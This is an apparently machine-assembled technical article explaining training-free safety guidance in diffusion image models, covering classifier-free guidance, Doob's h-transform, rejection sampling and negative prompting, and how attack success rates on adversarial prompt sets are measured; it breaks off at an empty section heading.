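# Safety guidance in diffusion models as conditioning of a random process

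## How a diffusion model makes an image and how it is steered

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes an image by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps. Stable Diffusion is an openly released diffusion model that turns a written prompt into an image. Such models learn from very large collections of pictures and can generate much of what those collections contain, including nudity, violence and near-copies of individual training images. Safety guidance methods alter the steps while the image is forming to keep such content out of the finished image, without changing the network itself.

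A diffusion model makes an image through a random process, since chance enters at every step. Generating a safe image means making that process end in a particular set of images. Probability theory gives an exact way to condition a random process on where it ends. Some safety methods start from this result, and others start from an intuition about what should push an image away from unsafe content.

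### Adding noise and taking it away

Training begins with the reverse of generation. Take a clean image $x_0$ and mix noise into it:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise, and $t$ runs from 0, the finished image, to 1, pure noise. As $t$ grows, $\alpha_t$ shrinks and the proportion of noise increases until practically nothing of the image remains. Generation runs from $t = 1$ to $t = 0$, so "early" in sampling means near $t = 1$.

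Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, wrote this corruption as a continuous process:

$$dx = f(x,t)\,dt + g(t)\,dw$$

The first term, the drift, moves $x$ predictably. The second adds random jitter from a Brownian motion $w$, with the noise coefficient $g$ setting its size. In one common version $f = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)x$ and $g = \sqrt{\beta(t)}$, so the image fades toward zero while noise fills the space it leaves. Nothing in this equation needs training. It becomes useful through a theorem that Anderson published in 1982: the same process, run backward in time, is again a diffusion, and it obeys

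$$dx = \left[f(x,t) - g(t)^2\,\nabla_x \log p_t(x)\right]dt + g(t)\,d\bar{w}$$

where $p_t$ is the density of noisy images at noise level $t$. Time runs downward here, so $dt$ is negative and the minus sign before the gradient becomes a push uphill, toward noisy images that are more probable. A single step of size $\delta$ makes this plain:

$$x_{t-\delta} = x_t - f\,\delta + g^2\,\nabla_x \log p_t(x_t)\,\delta + g\sqrt{\delta}\,z$$

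with fresh Gaussian noise $z$ each time. The gradient $\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$ is the score. It is the only unknown in the equation, and learning it is the network's whole job.

Nobody can compute the score of all photographs directly, so training takes a detour. The network receives a noisy image and has to guess the noise in it, or equivalently the clean image underneath, under a squared-error penalty. The best guess under that penalty is an average, $E[x_0 \mid x_t]$, over every clean image that could have produced $x_t$, each weighted by its probability. This average is the denoiser. Tweedie's formula, which Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026), in *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, prove in a few lines, ties it to the score:

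$$\nabla_x \log p_t(x) = \frac{\alpha_t\,E[x_0 \mid x_t = x] - x}{\sigma_t^2}$$

Whoever has one has the other.

As a toy example, suppose the only "images" were the numbers $-1$ and $+1$, equally common. The denoiser is then $\tanh(\alpha_t x/\sigma_t^2)$. Early in sampling, its output is close to 0, the average of the two, which resembles neither. Late in sampling, it moves close to $-1$ or $+1$. The early guesses of real denoisers are similarly blurred averages of many possible images. Any safety method that uses the denoiser's guess to predict whether the final image will be unsafe therefore has only a blurred image to inspect early in sampling.

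The reverse process also has a deterministic counterpart. Song and colleagues derived an ordinary differential equation that drops the jitter and halves the score term:

$$dx = \left[f(x,t) - \tfrac{1}{2}g(t)^2\,\nabla_x \log p_t(x)\right]dt$$

The deterministic version of the process produces the same distribution of images as the random version at every noise level, although the individual paths differ. The starting noise alone determines the final image. Many fast samplers are deterministic.

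### Working in a compressed space

Stable Diffusion runs this process on compressed images instead of pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, wanted to reduce the computation needed for pixel-space models, which often took hundreds of GPU-days to train and about five days on one GPU to produce 50,000 samples. They first trained an autoencoder, which has an encoder that compresses an image into a smaller array, called the latent, and a decoder that restores the image from it. Diffusion then runs entirely on latents, and a single pass through the decoder turns the finished latent into a picture. The prompt enters through cross-attention, a kind of network layer that relates each part of the latent to the encoded words.

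The autoencoder stays fixed throughout. According to *SDXL* (2023), which describes a later version of Stable Diffusion, the diffusion model composes most of what is in the picture, and a better autoencoder improves the fine local detail. In the equations above, $x$ now stands for a latent, but safety is still a property of pictures, so a latent counts as safe when its decoded image is safe. An off-the-shelf nudity detector cannot be applied directly to a half-noised latent, so it is necessary either to decode the denoiser's estimate first or to train a new detector on noisy latents.

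### Guidance from Bayes' rule

Suppose that the image should satisfy some condition $c$, such as "shows a corgi". Bayes' rule at noise level $t$, followed by a logarithm and a gradient, gives

$$p_t(x \mid c) = p_t(x)\,p_t(c \mid x)\,/\,p(c)$$

$$\nabla_x \log p_t(x \mid c) = \nabla_x \log p_t(x) + \nabla_x \log p_t(c \mid x)$$

The term $p(c)$ does not depend on $x$, so its gradient is zero. The conditional score is therefore the ordinary score plus the gradient of the log-probability that a classifier assigns to $c$ given the noisy image. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, trained such classifiers on noisy images, added their gradients during sampling, and called the method classifier guidance. In the random sampler, the extra term shifts the mean of each step by the step's variance times the gradient. A deterministic sampler uses the summed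 score in place of the ordinary one.

The formula holds in the toy world. If $c$ means "the number is $+1$", adding the classifier's gradient to the score gives exactly $(\alpha_t - x)/\sigma_t^2$, which is the score of a noised $+1$.

In practice people multiply the classifier term by a number $\lambda$, the guidance scale. Bayes' rule gives $\lambda = 1$. Dhariwal and Nichol tested this value on an unconditional model of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classifier gave the intended class a probability of around 50% in the final samples, but the samples did not look like that class. FID, which measures distance from real images (lower is better), was 26.2 without guidance, 33.0 at scale 1 and 12.0 at scale 10. With a perfect score, a perfect classifier and infinitely small steps, scale 1 would have been enough, so the poor results must come from errors in at least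 one of these.

Raising the scale from 1 to 10 reduced recall, the share of real images that resemble something the model generates, from 0.65 to 0.44. This happens because $\lambda \nabla_x \log p(c \mid x)$ is the gradient of $\log p(c \mid x)^\lambda$, and raising a probability to a high power favours the images to which the classifier assigns the highest probability of belonging to the class. The pictures therefore become more typical of the class and less varied.

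Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the classifier. They disliked having to train a second network on noisy images, and they also worried that following a classifier's gradient amounts to an adversarial attack on it, which might flatter any quality measure that is itself based on a classifier. Their substitute is Bayes' rule read backward: the classifier's gradient equals the conditional score minus the unconditional one. One network can supply both, provided that training blanks out the condition at random for some fraction of the examples. Writing $s$ for the learned score, the sampler uses

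$$\tilde{s}(x,c) = s(x) + \lambda\,\left[s(x,c) - s(x)\right]$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the prompt has no effect, at $\lambda = 1$ the formula returns the conditional score, and above 1 it overshoots that score. Conventions vary in the literature. Ho and Salimans use $w = \lambda - 1$, so their $w = 0$ corresponds to $\lambda = 1$. Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion rely on this formula to follow a prompt.

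Ho and Salimans point out that the difference between two network outputs need not be the gradient of any classifier. Also, for $\lambda > 1$ the samples do not follow the sharpened distribution one would expect from the formula, and Mirafzali and Marinescu explain why.

### What safety guidance is for

Putting "no nudity" in the prompt is an unreliable safeguard because text-to-image models handle negation badly. Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, give the example of a gentleman "without a mustache", a prompt that almost guarantees a mustache. A user who wants unsafe content is also unlikely to add "no nudity". Safety guidance therefore acts inside the sampler, usually by changing the score or the prompt's encoded form, and sometimes by comparing the partly formed image with images it should not resemble.

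Retraining instead changes the weights so that the model can no longer draw the unwanted content. This is an advantage for openly released models, because anyone who runs the code can delete a guidance term but cannot easily restore what has been removed from the weights. Koulischer and colleagues note that it is difficult to remove the target without harming the rest of what the model can draw. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) includes a retraining method called RECE in its comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4. On one set of adversarial prompts, RECE cut the share of unsafe images from 79.7% to 17.7%, but FID on ordinary prompts worsened from 25.0 to 33.9. Guidance needs no retraining, and an operator can adjust it for each request, but guidance strong enough to remove nudity can also damage harmless images.

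### How researchers keep score

The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate (ASR). *EGLOCE* (2026), another training-free method, defines it as the fraction of adversarial prompts that still produce nude content. The prompts come from public collections built to get past safeguards, such as Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion and P4D. A detector, most often NudeNet, judges the images by finding exposed body parts and giving each a confidence score. A threshold on this score determines whether a detection counts, and *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026), a retraining method, follows earlier work in setting it at 0.6.

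An ASR depends heavily on the detector. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) tests DICE, a method for erasing concepts from models that need only a few sampling steps. On SD3.5 Turbo with DICE, NudeNet flags 3.2% of images and a second detector, SD-Checker, flags 43.1%. With DICE applied to both models, NudeNet flags a smaller share of images from SD3.5 Turbo than from FLUX Schnell, but SD-Checker flags a larger share. Within each model, however, both detectors rank the variants of DICE identically, which suggests that comparisons on a single model with a single detector have some value, while the absolute rates have little.

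Each starting noise gives a different image, so whether a prompt produces a failure depends partly on chance. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) tested a retraining method called RECELER on 200 prompts. With one fixed seed per prompt, 7 images failed (3.5%). With twenty random seeds per prompt, 251 of 4,000 failed (6.3%). The paper also puts models both trained and graded with NudeNet in a separate table, which it labels a diagnostic. This caution is right, because any method that optimises against a detector may learn to produce images the detector misses.

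Image quality needs its own measures, because a sampler that returned only grey squares would have an ASR of zero. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. It passes real and generated images through Inception, an image-recognition network, and summarises each set of outputs by its mean $m$ and covariance $C$. The distance between the two Gaussians with these moments is

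$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m - m_r\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C + C_r - 2(C\,C_r)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $r$ marks the real images. The CLIP score measures fit to the prompt. CLIP is a pair of networks that map images and texts into one space, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two. *CLIPScore* (2021) multiplies this cosine by 2.5 for readability. Safety papers tend to report values near 31, which look like the plain cosine times 100.

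Safety papers usually compute both on harmless captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, so the numbers show collateral damage but not whether a sampler has kept to the model's own distribution. *Decoupled Safety Control* reports an FID of 25.0 for unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 21.0 for the same model under the best-scoring safeguard, which means the safeguard brought the images closer to real photographs. That may well be welcome, but almost every image from a harmless prompt is already safe, so a method that only excluded unsafe images should have left the FID about the same.

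### The distribution to aim for

The plainest safeguard leaves the sampler alone and checks the finished picture. If it fails, throw it away and draw again. Statisticians call this rejection sampling, and for a given prompt $c$ it draws from exactly

$$p_{\text{safe}}(x \mid c) = \frac{p(x \mid c)\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ is safe}]}{P(\text{safe} \mid c)}$$

Unsafe images get probability zero, and the relative probabilities of safe images stay the same. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) defines its safe distribution in the same way, but uses the density of the training data instead of the model's. The result depends on how accurately the detector identifies unsafe images, and redrawing until an image passes is slow for prompts that usually produce unsafe ones. On the MMA-Diffusion prompts, *Decoupled Safety Control* reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 96.2% for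 the unprotected model. For a prompt that fails at that rate, the model must generate about 26 complete images on average to get one that passes. A filter that refuses instead of redrawing is quick, but the user gets no image when it refuses.

Guidance is meant to produce a safe image in a single run. The h-transform, the exact method from probability theory, would do this with the same distribution as redrawing until an image is safe. Most practical methods instead add some other term to the score or change the prompt, and their papers then report a lower attack success rate (ASR). Many different distributions could give a lower ASR, so for each method we still need to ask whether it samples from the model's distribution restricted to safe images or from another distribution that nobody has specified.

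## What exact conditioning on a safe image requires

Rejection sampling judges an image only once it is finished. To reach the same distribution in a single run, the sampler has to know at every step how likely the current noisy state is to end as a safe image. The conditioning function $h$ is this probability:

$$h_t(x) = P(x_0 \text{ is safe} \mid x_t = x)$$

At $t = 1$ the noise contains almost no information about the final image, so $h$ is nearly constant and equals the overall share of safe images. At $t = 0$ it is 1 on safe images and 0 on unsafe ones. Between these times $h$ varies smoothly, and a sampler that must end at a safe image has to shift its steps in the direction in which $\log h$ increases. Joseph Doob showed in 1957 how to reweight Brownian motion by such a function, and the general method is now called the h-transform.

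### From Bayes' rule to an extra drift

Consider one step from $x_t$ to a slightly less noisy $x_s$, with $s < t$. Bayes' rule gives the probability of this step in a run that ends safely:

$$p(x_s \mid x_t, \text{safe}) = p(x_s \mid x_t)\,\frac{P(\text{safe} \mid x_s, x_t)}{P(\text{safe} \mid x_t)} = p(x_s \mid x_t)\,\frac{h_s(x_s)}{h_t(x_t)}$$

The second equality holds because the process has no memory, so once $x_s$ is known, the earlier state $x_t$ gives no further information about the final image. In the conditioned process, the probability of each step is therefore its original probability multiplied by the factor by which that step changes the chance of a safe image.

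For a small step of size $\delta$, the original step is Gaussian with variance $g^2\delta$. Over such a short distance $\log h$ is almost a straight line. Multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a straight line leaves its variance alone and moves its mean by the variance times the slope, here $g^2\delta\,\nabla \log h$. The reverse process becomes

$$dx = \left[f - g^2\left(\nabla \log p_t + \nabla \log h_t\right)\right]dt + g\,d\bar{w}$$

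The drift gains a term, and the jitter stays the same. Didi, Vargas and colleagues (2023) used this equation in *A framework for conditional diffusion modelling with applications in protein design* to classify existing ways of conditioning diffusion models, most of which approximate $h$. They also note that $\nabla \log h$ is a difference of two scores. Since $p_t(x \mid \text{safe}) = p_t(x)\,h_t(x)/P(\text{safe})$, the sum inside the round brackets is the score of noised safe images. The h-transform is therefore classifier guidance at scale 1, with a classifier that returns the true probability of a safe ending.

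Guo, Tang and Xu (2026), in *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint*, prove that this process ends in exactly the model's own distribution restricted to the chosen set. Because $h$ jumps from 1 to 0 at the edge of the set at the last instant, and its gradient there becomes infinite, they follow the process to just before the end and then take the limit.

### The same correction written with denoisers

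Several safety methods never compute $h$. They compare the model's ordinary prediction with a prediction for unsafe images and move away from the latter. To see when this is right, write $D$ for the data denoiser $E[x_0 \mid x_t]$, and $D_{\text{safe}}$ and $D_{\text{unsafe}}$ for the same average taken over safe or unsafe images only. The overall average is a mixture of the two:

$$D = h\,D_{\text{safe}} + (1-h)\,D_{\text{unsafe}}$$

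Solving for the safe denoiser gives

$$D_{\text{safe}} = D + \frac{1-h}{h}\,\left(D - D_{\text{unsafe}}\right)$$

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) prove this identity in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models* and build a method on it. The fraction is the posterior odds, the probability that the noisy state will become an unsafe image divided by the probability that it will become a safe one.

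Koulischer and colleagues reach the same weight from the score. Write $u = 1 - h$ for the probability of an unsafe ending. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla \log h = \nabla \log(1-u) = -\frac{u}{1-u}\,\nabla \log u$$

By Bayes' rule, $\nabla \log u$ is the score of noised unsafe images minus the ordinary score, and Tweedie's formula turns that difference into $(\alpha_t/\sigma_t^2)(D_{\text{unsafe}} - D)$. Hence

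$$\nabla \log h = \frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t^2}\,\frac{u}{1-u}\,\left(D - D_{\text{unsafe}}\right) = \frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t^2}\,\left(D_{\text{safe}} - D\right)$$

So adding $\nabla \log h$ to the score is the same as pushing the denoiser away from the unsafe prediction with a weight equal to the posterior odds.

Suppose 80% of the data sit at $+1$, which is safe, and 20% at $-1$, which is unsafe, and we add noise of standard deviation 1 with $\alpha_t = 1$. A noisy value of $x = -0.5$ is $e^{1} \approx 2.72$ times as likely under the Gaussian centered at $-1$ as under the one centered at $+1$. Multiplying by the prior odds of 0.25 gives posterior odds of 0.68 that the original point was unsafe. The data denoiser returns 0.19, and the unsafe denoiser always returns $-1$. The corrected value is $0.19 + 0.68 \times 1.19 = 1$, the only safe point. The table repeats the calculation at two other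 values of $x$ and shows the results of keeping the weight at 0.68 everywhere.

| Noisy value $x$ | Posterior odds | Data denoiser | Corrected with the odds | Corrected with a fixed 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-2$ | 13.65 | $-0.86$ | 1 | $-0.77$ |
| $-0.5$ | 0.68 | 0.19 | 1 | 1 |
| $+1$ | 0.034 | 0.93 | 1 | 2.25 |

The fixed weight is far too weak when the state is heading for the unsafe point. When the state is already safe, the weight pushes the prediction to 2.25, where there is no data. Koulischer and colleagues ran a similar check on one-dimensional mixtures of bell curves. The sampler reproduced the distribution without the unwanted curve when it used the exact odds, but missed that distribution completely when it used a fixed weight. They add that such a stark failure in one dimension may not carry over to images.

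Kim and colleagues varied the size of the weight in a two-dimensional experiment. When the weight was half the exact odds, some samples still landed in the unsafe region. When it equaled the odds, the samples stayed out of the unsafe region and covered the whole safe region. When it was twice the odds, the samples also avoided a strip of the safe region around the unsafe region.

### The smallest departure from the base model

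A sampler that never gives an unsafe image has to differ from the base model, and there is a least amount by which it must differ. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, the average of $\log(q/p)$ over samples from $q$. Let $p$ be the base model's distribution and $q$ any distribution that puts no mass on unsafe images. On safe images $p = P(\text{safe})\,p_{\text{safe}}$, so

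$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_{\text{safe}}) - \log P(\text{safe})$$

The first term on the right is zero only when $q = p_{\text{safe}}$, so the conditional distribution is the nearest safe one, at a divergence of $-\log P(\text{safe})$. If 90% of a prompt's images are safe, this divergence is 0.105 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If only 3.8% are safe, it is 3.27 nats. Every perfectly safe method has at least this much divergence, and any excess measures how much the method distorts the mixture of safe images.

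The same accounting applies to whole runs. Suppose a sampler adds some push $v$ to the drift and leaves the noise alone. Girsanov's theorem, which Mirafzali and Marinescu state in general form, gives the divergence between the steered and unsteered runs as the divergence between their starting distributions plus

$$\frac{1}{2}\,E\int \frac{|v_t(x_t)|^2}{g(t)^2}\,dt$$

Control theorists call this integral the energy of the push. For runs conditioned to end safely, the energy is again exactly $-\log P(\text{safe})$, because conditioning multiplies the probability of every run that ends safely by the same factor $1/P(\text{safe})$. No other push that makes every run end safely has lower energy, since two sets of runs differ at least as much as their final images do. The h-transform is therefore the control of least energy. *DEFT* (Denker, Didi and colleagues, 2024) turns the control problem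 into a possible training objective for a small network that supplies the missing drift.

Mirafzali and Marinescu note in their survey that the classical theorem behind this kind of control, by Boué and Dupuis, covers only costs with an upper bound. Forbidding unsafe images amounts to an infinite cost, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The argument above avoids this difficulty by conditioning directly. Replacing the ban with a large finite penalty solves a different problem, in which some unsafe images remain.

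### Where exactness is lost

The derivation assumed an exact score, an exact $h$, the right starting distribution, a guidance scale of 1 and infinitely small steps. Real samplers violate each of these assumptions, with different consequences.

If $h$ describes the model's own runs, the h-transform conditions the model's output correctly, however poor the learned score is. Errors in the score matter if the target is the distribution of the training data, or if $h$ comes from adding noise to real photographs. Guo, Tang and Xu bound these errors in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If the safe share of the data is at least $\rho$, conditioning can multiply the model's error by up to $3/(2\rho)$. That factor is 1.7 for $\rho = 0.9$ and 39 for $\rho = 0.038$. Total variation never exceeds 1, so in the second case the bound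 is uninformative once the original error reaches 2.6%. They also prove a bound without the factor $1/\rho$, in a measure based on the distance between samples, but it requires strongly log-concave densities, which have a single peak, and a model that draws both portraits and landscapes is unlikely to meet that requirement.

The conditioning function is usually the hardest part. It is an average over all the images that a noisy state could become, and a common shortcut is to run the detector once on the average image. In the two-point example at $x = -0.5$, the average is 0.19. A detector that judges by sign would pass it, although the chance of an unsafe ending is 40%. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Doob's h-Transform*, avoid the shortcut by simulating several continuations from the current state and counting those that meet the condition.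 Because $\nabla \log h$ equals $\nabla h / h$, their estimate explodes when few or none of the continuations succeed. They set a minimum value for the denominator, which keeps the computation stable but makes the push weaker than the exact one. They attribute the problem to the base model, which rarely meets the condition in such cases.

The starting distribution needs a correction too. Among runs that end in a safe image, the starting noise has density proportional to $h_1(x)$ times the usual density. A sampler that starts from ordinary noise and follows the exact drift still produces only safe images, but in slightly wrong proportions, because it starts too often from points that rarely lead to safe images. Denker and colleagues show that the gap shrinks exponentially with the length of the process for the common noising process in which the image fades as noise replaces it. Guo, Tang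 and Xu include the corrected start in their theorem, but their algorithms start from ordinary noise and their error bound omits the difference, which is small when the start is nearly pure noise.

The scale is more treacherous. At $t = 0$ the function $h$ is either 0 or 1, and raising it to a power $\lambda$ changes nothing, so one might expect any positive guidance scale to give the same safe distribution. Mirafzali and Marinescu explain why it does not. At each noise level, multiplying the guidance term by $\lambda$ gives the score of $p_t h_t^\lambda$, but for $\lambda \neq 1$ these densities are not the noised versions of any single distribution, and the sampler does not follow them. Girsanov's formula puts a number on the error. Up to the small difference at the start, the divergence of the guided runs from the correctly conditioned ones is

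$$(1-\lambda)^2 \times \left(-\log P(\text{safe})\right)$$

Half the correct push leaves a quarter of the original divergence, and twice the correct push leaves as much as no push. This divergence is between whole runs, so the finished images may differ less. Doubling the push thins out safe images near the border, whereas omitting it lets unsafe images through. An operator may well prefer the first error, but the result is no longer the model's distribution restricted to safe images.

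Finite steps matter most near the end of sampling. Zhu and colleagues, like most practitioners, compute the correction once per step and hold it constant until the next. But the exact correction can grow roughly in inverse proportion to the remaining time, a rate that Guo, Tang and Xu treat as natural in their analysis. A sampler with a few dozen equal steps can therefore cross the border of the safe set before the correction is updated, so a discretised h-transform no longer guarantees that every image is safe.

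### Samplers without noise

The derivation of the extra drift relied on the jitter in each step, and many fast samplers have none. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *h-Flow*, an image-editing method, that the h-transform is undefined for such samplers. When the next state is certain, there are no alternative steps to reweight. The starting noise already decides whether the image will be safe, so the probability of a safe ending is 0 or 1 and has no slope to follow.

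The conditional score still works. Taking $h$ from the random process and putting the summed score into the deterministic equation gives

$$dx = \left[f - \tfrac{1}{2}g^2\left(\nabla \log p_t + \nabla \log h_t\right)\right]dt$$

A deterministic sampler produces the right distribution of noisy images at every noise level, and so of finished ones, with half the correction that the random sampler needs. *h-Flow* applies this to rectified flow, a family of deterministic models that mix image and noise along a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$. It constructs a random process with the same distribution at every noise level, with $g^2 = 2t/(1-t)$, and takes $h$ from that process. By Tweedie's formula, the change to the model's velocity $dx/dt$ is $-(D_{\text{safe}} - D)/t$. The safe-denoiser identity therefore holds unchanged for deterministic models.

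Exact conditioning can still change individual images that were already safe. Suppose the data were the numbers 0, 1 and 2, equally common, with 0 unsafe. In one dimension a deterministic sampler preserves order, so it sends the lowest third of starting noises to 0, the middle third to 1 and the top third to 2. The conditioned sampler sends the lower half to 1 and the upper half to 2. A starting noise just above the median therefore changes from 1 to 2, even though 1 was already safe. Comparing images seed by seed, as many papers do in their figures, can make an exact method look intrusive for this reason.

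### Redrawing until the image is safe

Rejection sampling needs none of these approximations. It leaves the score unchanged, uses the detector only on finished images, where detectors work best, and conditions the model's actual output, including its errors. It also works for deterministic samplers if each attempt starts from fresh noise.

Exact conditioning takes $1/P(\text{safe})$ runs per image on average. For a prompt with 90% safe images this is 1.1 runs, so there seems to be little reason to prefer an approximate method. A prompt that fails as often as the MMA-Diffusion prompts do would take 26 runs on average, or about 1,300 steps at the 50 steps per image that Kim and colleagues use, and one request in twenty would need more than 77 runs. The average for the whole collection is higher than 26, because the failure rate is averaged over a thousand prompts and the worst prompts need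 disproportionately more runs.

Guidance is meant to replace these runs with one, but a result by Gupta and colleagues, reported by Mirafzali and Marinescu, limits what it can do in general. The result concerns a related problem, sampling images that agree with a set of noisy measurements. Under standard assumptions from cryptography, there are cases where the unconditioned model samples quickly but no fast algorithm can sample the conditional distribution even approximately. Under a stronger assumption, rejection sampling is essentially the best method. These are worst cases built for the proof, and avoiding nudity in photographs is probably much easier. Still, the result rules out a general method that is always both fast and nearly exact. A practical method has to exploit something about its particular problem or do computation in advance, as Guo, Tang and Xu do when they learn $h$ from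 many runs of the base model and then reuse it.

### What conditioning leaves open

In practice, a detector and a threshold define the set of safe images. With NudeNet at its usual threshold, a perfect $h$ would be the probability that the nudity score stays below 0.6. Exact conditioning then keeps the unsafe images that the detector misses and makes them a larger share of the output. Suppose NudeNet flags 96.2% of a prompt's images and misses a further 1% that a person would call unsafe. Those missed images make up 26% of the 3.8% that pass, so about a quarter of the images that users received would be unsafe, even though the measured attack success rate would be zero.

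A yes-or-no verdict also describes harm crudely. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that judging sexual content requires looking at several attributes, such as nakedness, sexual acts and poses, and at where they appear in the image.

Defining the unwanted content in words raises another problem. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) argues that "everything except this concept" is not one coherent class, which leaves the posterior probability ambiguous. This objection applies when the only definition is a phrase such as "nudity", but not when a detector supplies the definition, since every finished image either passes or fails. A text-to-image model can predict what an image with that caption looks like, but not what share of all images the phrase covers, and the odds depend on that share. The paper also notes that the odds are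 very sensitive when the probability is near 1. Raising the estimated probability of an unsafe ending from 0.50 to 0.51 moves the odds from 1.00 to 1.04, whereas raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 moves them from 49 to 99. Implementations therefore cap the probability, so they depart from the exact weight in the states that most need correcting.

When a prompt nearly always produces unsafe images, the conditional distribution covers only the remaining few per cent. Some of these images may be tasteful versions of the request, and others may be pictures in which the model failed to follow the prompt. Conditioning keeps both kinds in their original proportions, and it is undefined when a prompt never produces a safe image. An operator might reasonably refuse such a request or rewrite it. Rewriting may serve the user better, but it changes the target by replacing $p(x \mid c)$ with the distribution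 for another prompt.

These considerations suggest four questions about any safety method. Which event does it exclude: images that a detector flags, images close to a set of examples, or images that fit a phrase? Which distribution does it target, and is that the model's own distribution for the user's prompt? Does the strength of its guidance follow the posterior odds, vanishing where the state is already safe and growing where it is not? Has anyone proved a bound on how far its output lies from the target?

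## Negative prompting and dynamic negative guidance

The most widely used way to keep something out of a generated image is a negative prompt, a second prompt that names the unwanted content. At every step, the sampler moves away from the network's prediction for that prompt. Koulischer and colleagues observe that all publicly available text-to-image models rely on some version of this method. Negative prompting moves in the same direction as the exact correction but uses a constant weight, while the exact weight equals the posterior odds and so changes from state to state.

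### Two versions of the formula

Classifier-free guidance moves the sampler toward a prompt by adding a multiple of the difference between the prompt's score and the score for an empty prompt. The original form of negative prompting subtracts this multiple. Writing $c_-$ for the unwanted content,

$$\tilde{s}(x) = s(x) - \lambda\,\left[s(x,c_-) - s(x)\right]$$

With an ordinary prompt $c_+$ as well, the network has to make three predictions per step: one for $c_+$, one for $c_-$ and one for the empty prompt. Desai and Vasconcelos (2024), in *Improving image synthesis with diffusion-negative sampling*, describe a shortcut that practitioners discovered, which puts the negative prompt in the place of the empty one:

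$$\tilde{s}(x) = s(x,c_-) + \lambda\,\left[s(x,c_+) - s(x,c_-)\right]$$

This version needs only two predictions and gives similar images at a slightly different scale. It has become the default in many models. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, use an equivalent form, which shows more clearly what the negative prompt contributes:

$$\tilde{s}(x) = s(x,c_+) + (\lambda - 1)\,\left[s(x,c_+) - s(x,c_-)\right]$$

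At $\lambda = 1$, the value that Bayes' rule gives for the ordinary prompt, the negative prompt has no effect. Raising $\lambda$ to make the image follow the ordinary prompt more closely also strengthens the push away from the negative prompt. At $\lambda = 7.5$, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, the negative prompt has a weight of 6.5, even if the image shows no sign of the unwanted content.

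### Dividing by a probability

By Bayes' rule, the difference $s(x,c_-) - s(x)$ is the gradient of $\log P(c_- \mid x)$. The sign-reversed formula is therefore the score of

$$\frac{p(x)}{P(c_- \mid x)^{\lambda}}$$

The exact target is $p(x)\,[1 - P(c_- \mid x)]$. Both expressions favour images that are unlikely to show the unwanted content, but they weight safe images very differently. For two images with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001 of being unsafe, the exact formula multiplies their densities by 0.99 and 0.9999, so their relative frequency hardly changes. With $\lambda = 1$, the formula for negative prompting multiplies the frequency of the second image relative to the first by 100.

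At low noise, a good classifier should give every safe image a probability of zero, which makes the quotient infinite. Koulischer and colleagues point out that the implied density may then have no finite total, in which case it isn't a probability distribution. Desai and Vasconcelos likewise note that $1/p(x \mid c)$ is improper for most prompts. They also sample with the sign-reversed formula to find out which images the model treats as the opposite of a prompt. For a prompt about a woman in a black dress on a red carpet, Stable Diffusion produced a house with a garden. A sampler conditioned on the absence of that woman should instead return the model's usual mixture of images, since she is absent from nearly all of them.

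In the two-point example, a constant weight corrects too little when the state is probably unsafe and too much when it is practically safe. As before, 80% of the data sit at $+1$ (safe) and 20% at $-1$ (unsafe), with noise of standard deviation 1. Negative prompting with $\lambda = 1$ changes the denoiser's output from $D$ to $D + (D - D_{\text{unsafe}})$. At $x = -2$, the state is very probably heading for the unsafe point. The data denoiser returns $-0.86$ and the unsafe denoiser $-1$, a difference of only 0.14. The exact weight of 13.65 moves the prediction to $+1$, but a weight of 1 moves it only to $-0.73$. At $x = +3$, the exact weight is 0.0006 because the state is already practically safe. The two predictions differ by 2, so a weight of 1 moves the prediction from 1.0 to 3.0, where there is no data. A weight of 1 is correct only at $x \approx -0.69$, where safe and unsafe endings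 are equally likely.

Negative prompting pushes a sample least when it is near the unwanted content and most when it is far away, because the push follows the gradient of $\log P(c_- \mid x)$. This logarithm is almost flat where the probability is close to 1 and steep where it is tiny, so the push continues even after the sample has no unwanted content left to avoid.

In this example, the implied density at this noise level consists of three bell curves, centered at $-1$, $+1$ and $+3$, which hold 0.1%, 0.9% and 99.0% of the probability. As the noise falls, the share at $+3$ approaches 100%. A sampler that follows these scores to the end returns $+3$ from every run that finishes on the safe side and $-1$ from every other run, so it never returns $+1$, the only safe point.

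Real images do not diverge like this. Koulischer and colleagues found the same misplaced push in two dimensions, with one unwanted point and two wanted ones, but they call negative prompting a valuable tool and say that more research is needed on how its flaws affect large models. It probably works partly because a real network's predictions for different prompts grow more alike as the image nears completion, when most of the picture is already settled, whereas the unsafe denoiser in the toy example returns $-1$ for every input. Even so, negative prompting does not sample from the model's distribution restricted to safe images, and a better choice of $\lambda$ cannot fix this.

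### Dynamic Negative Guidance

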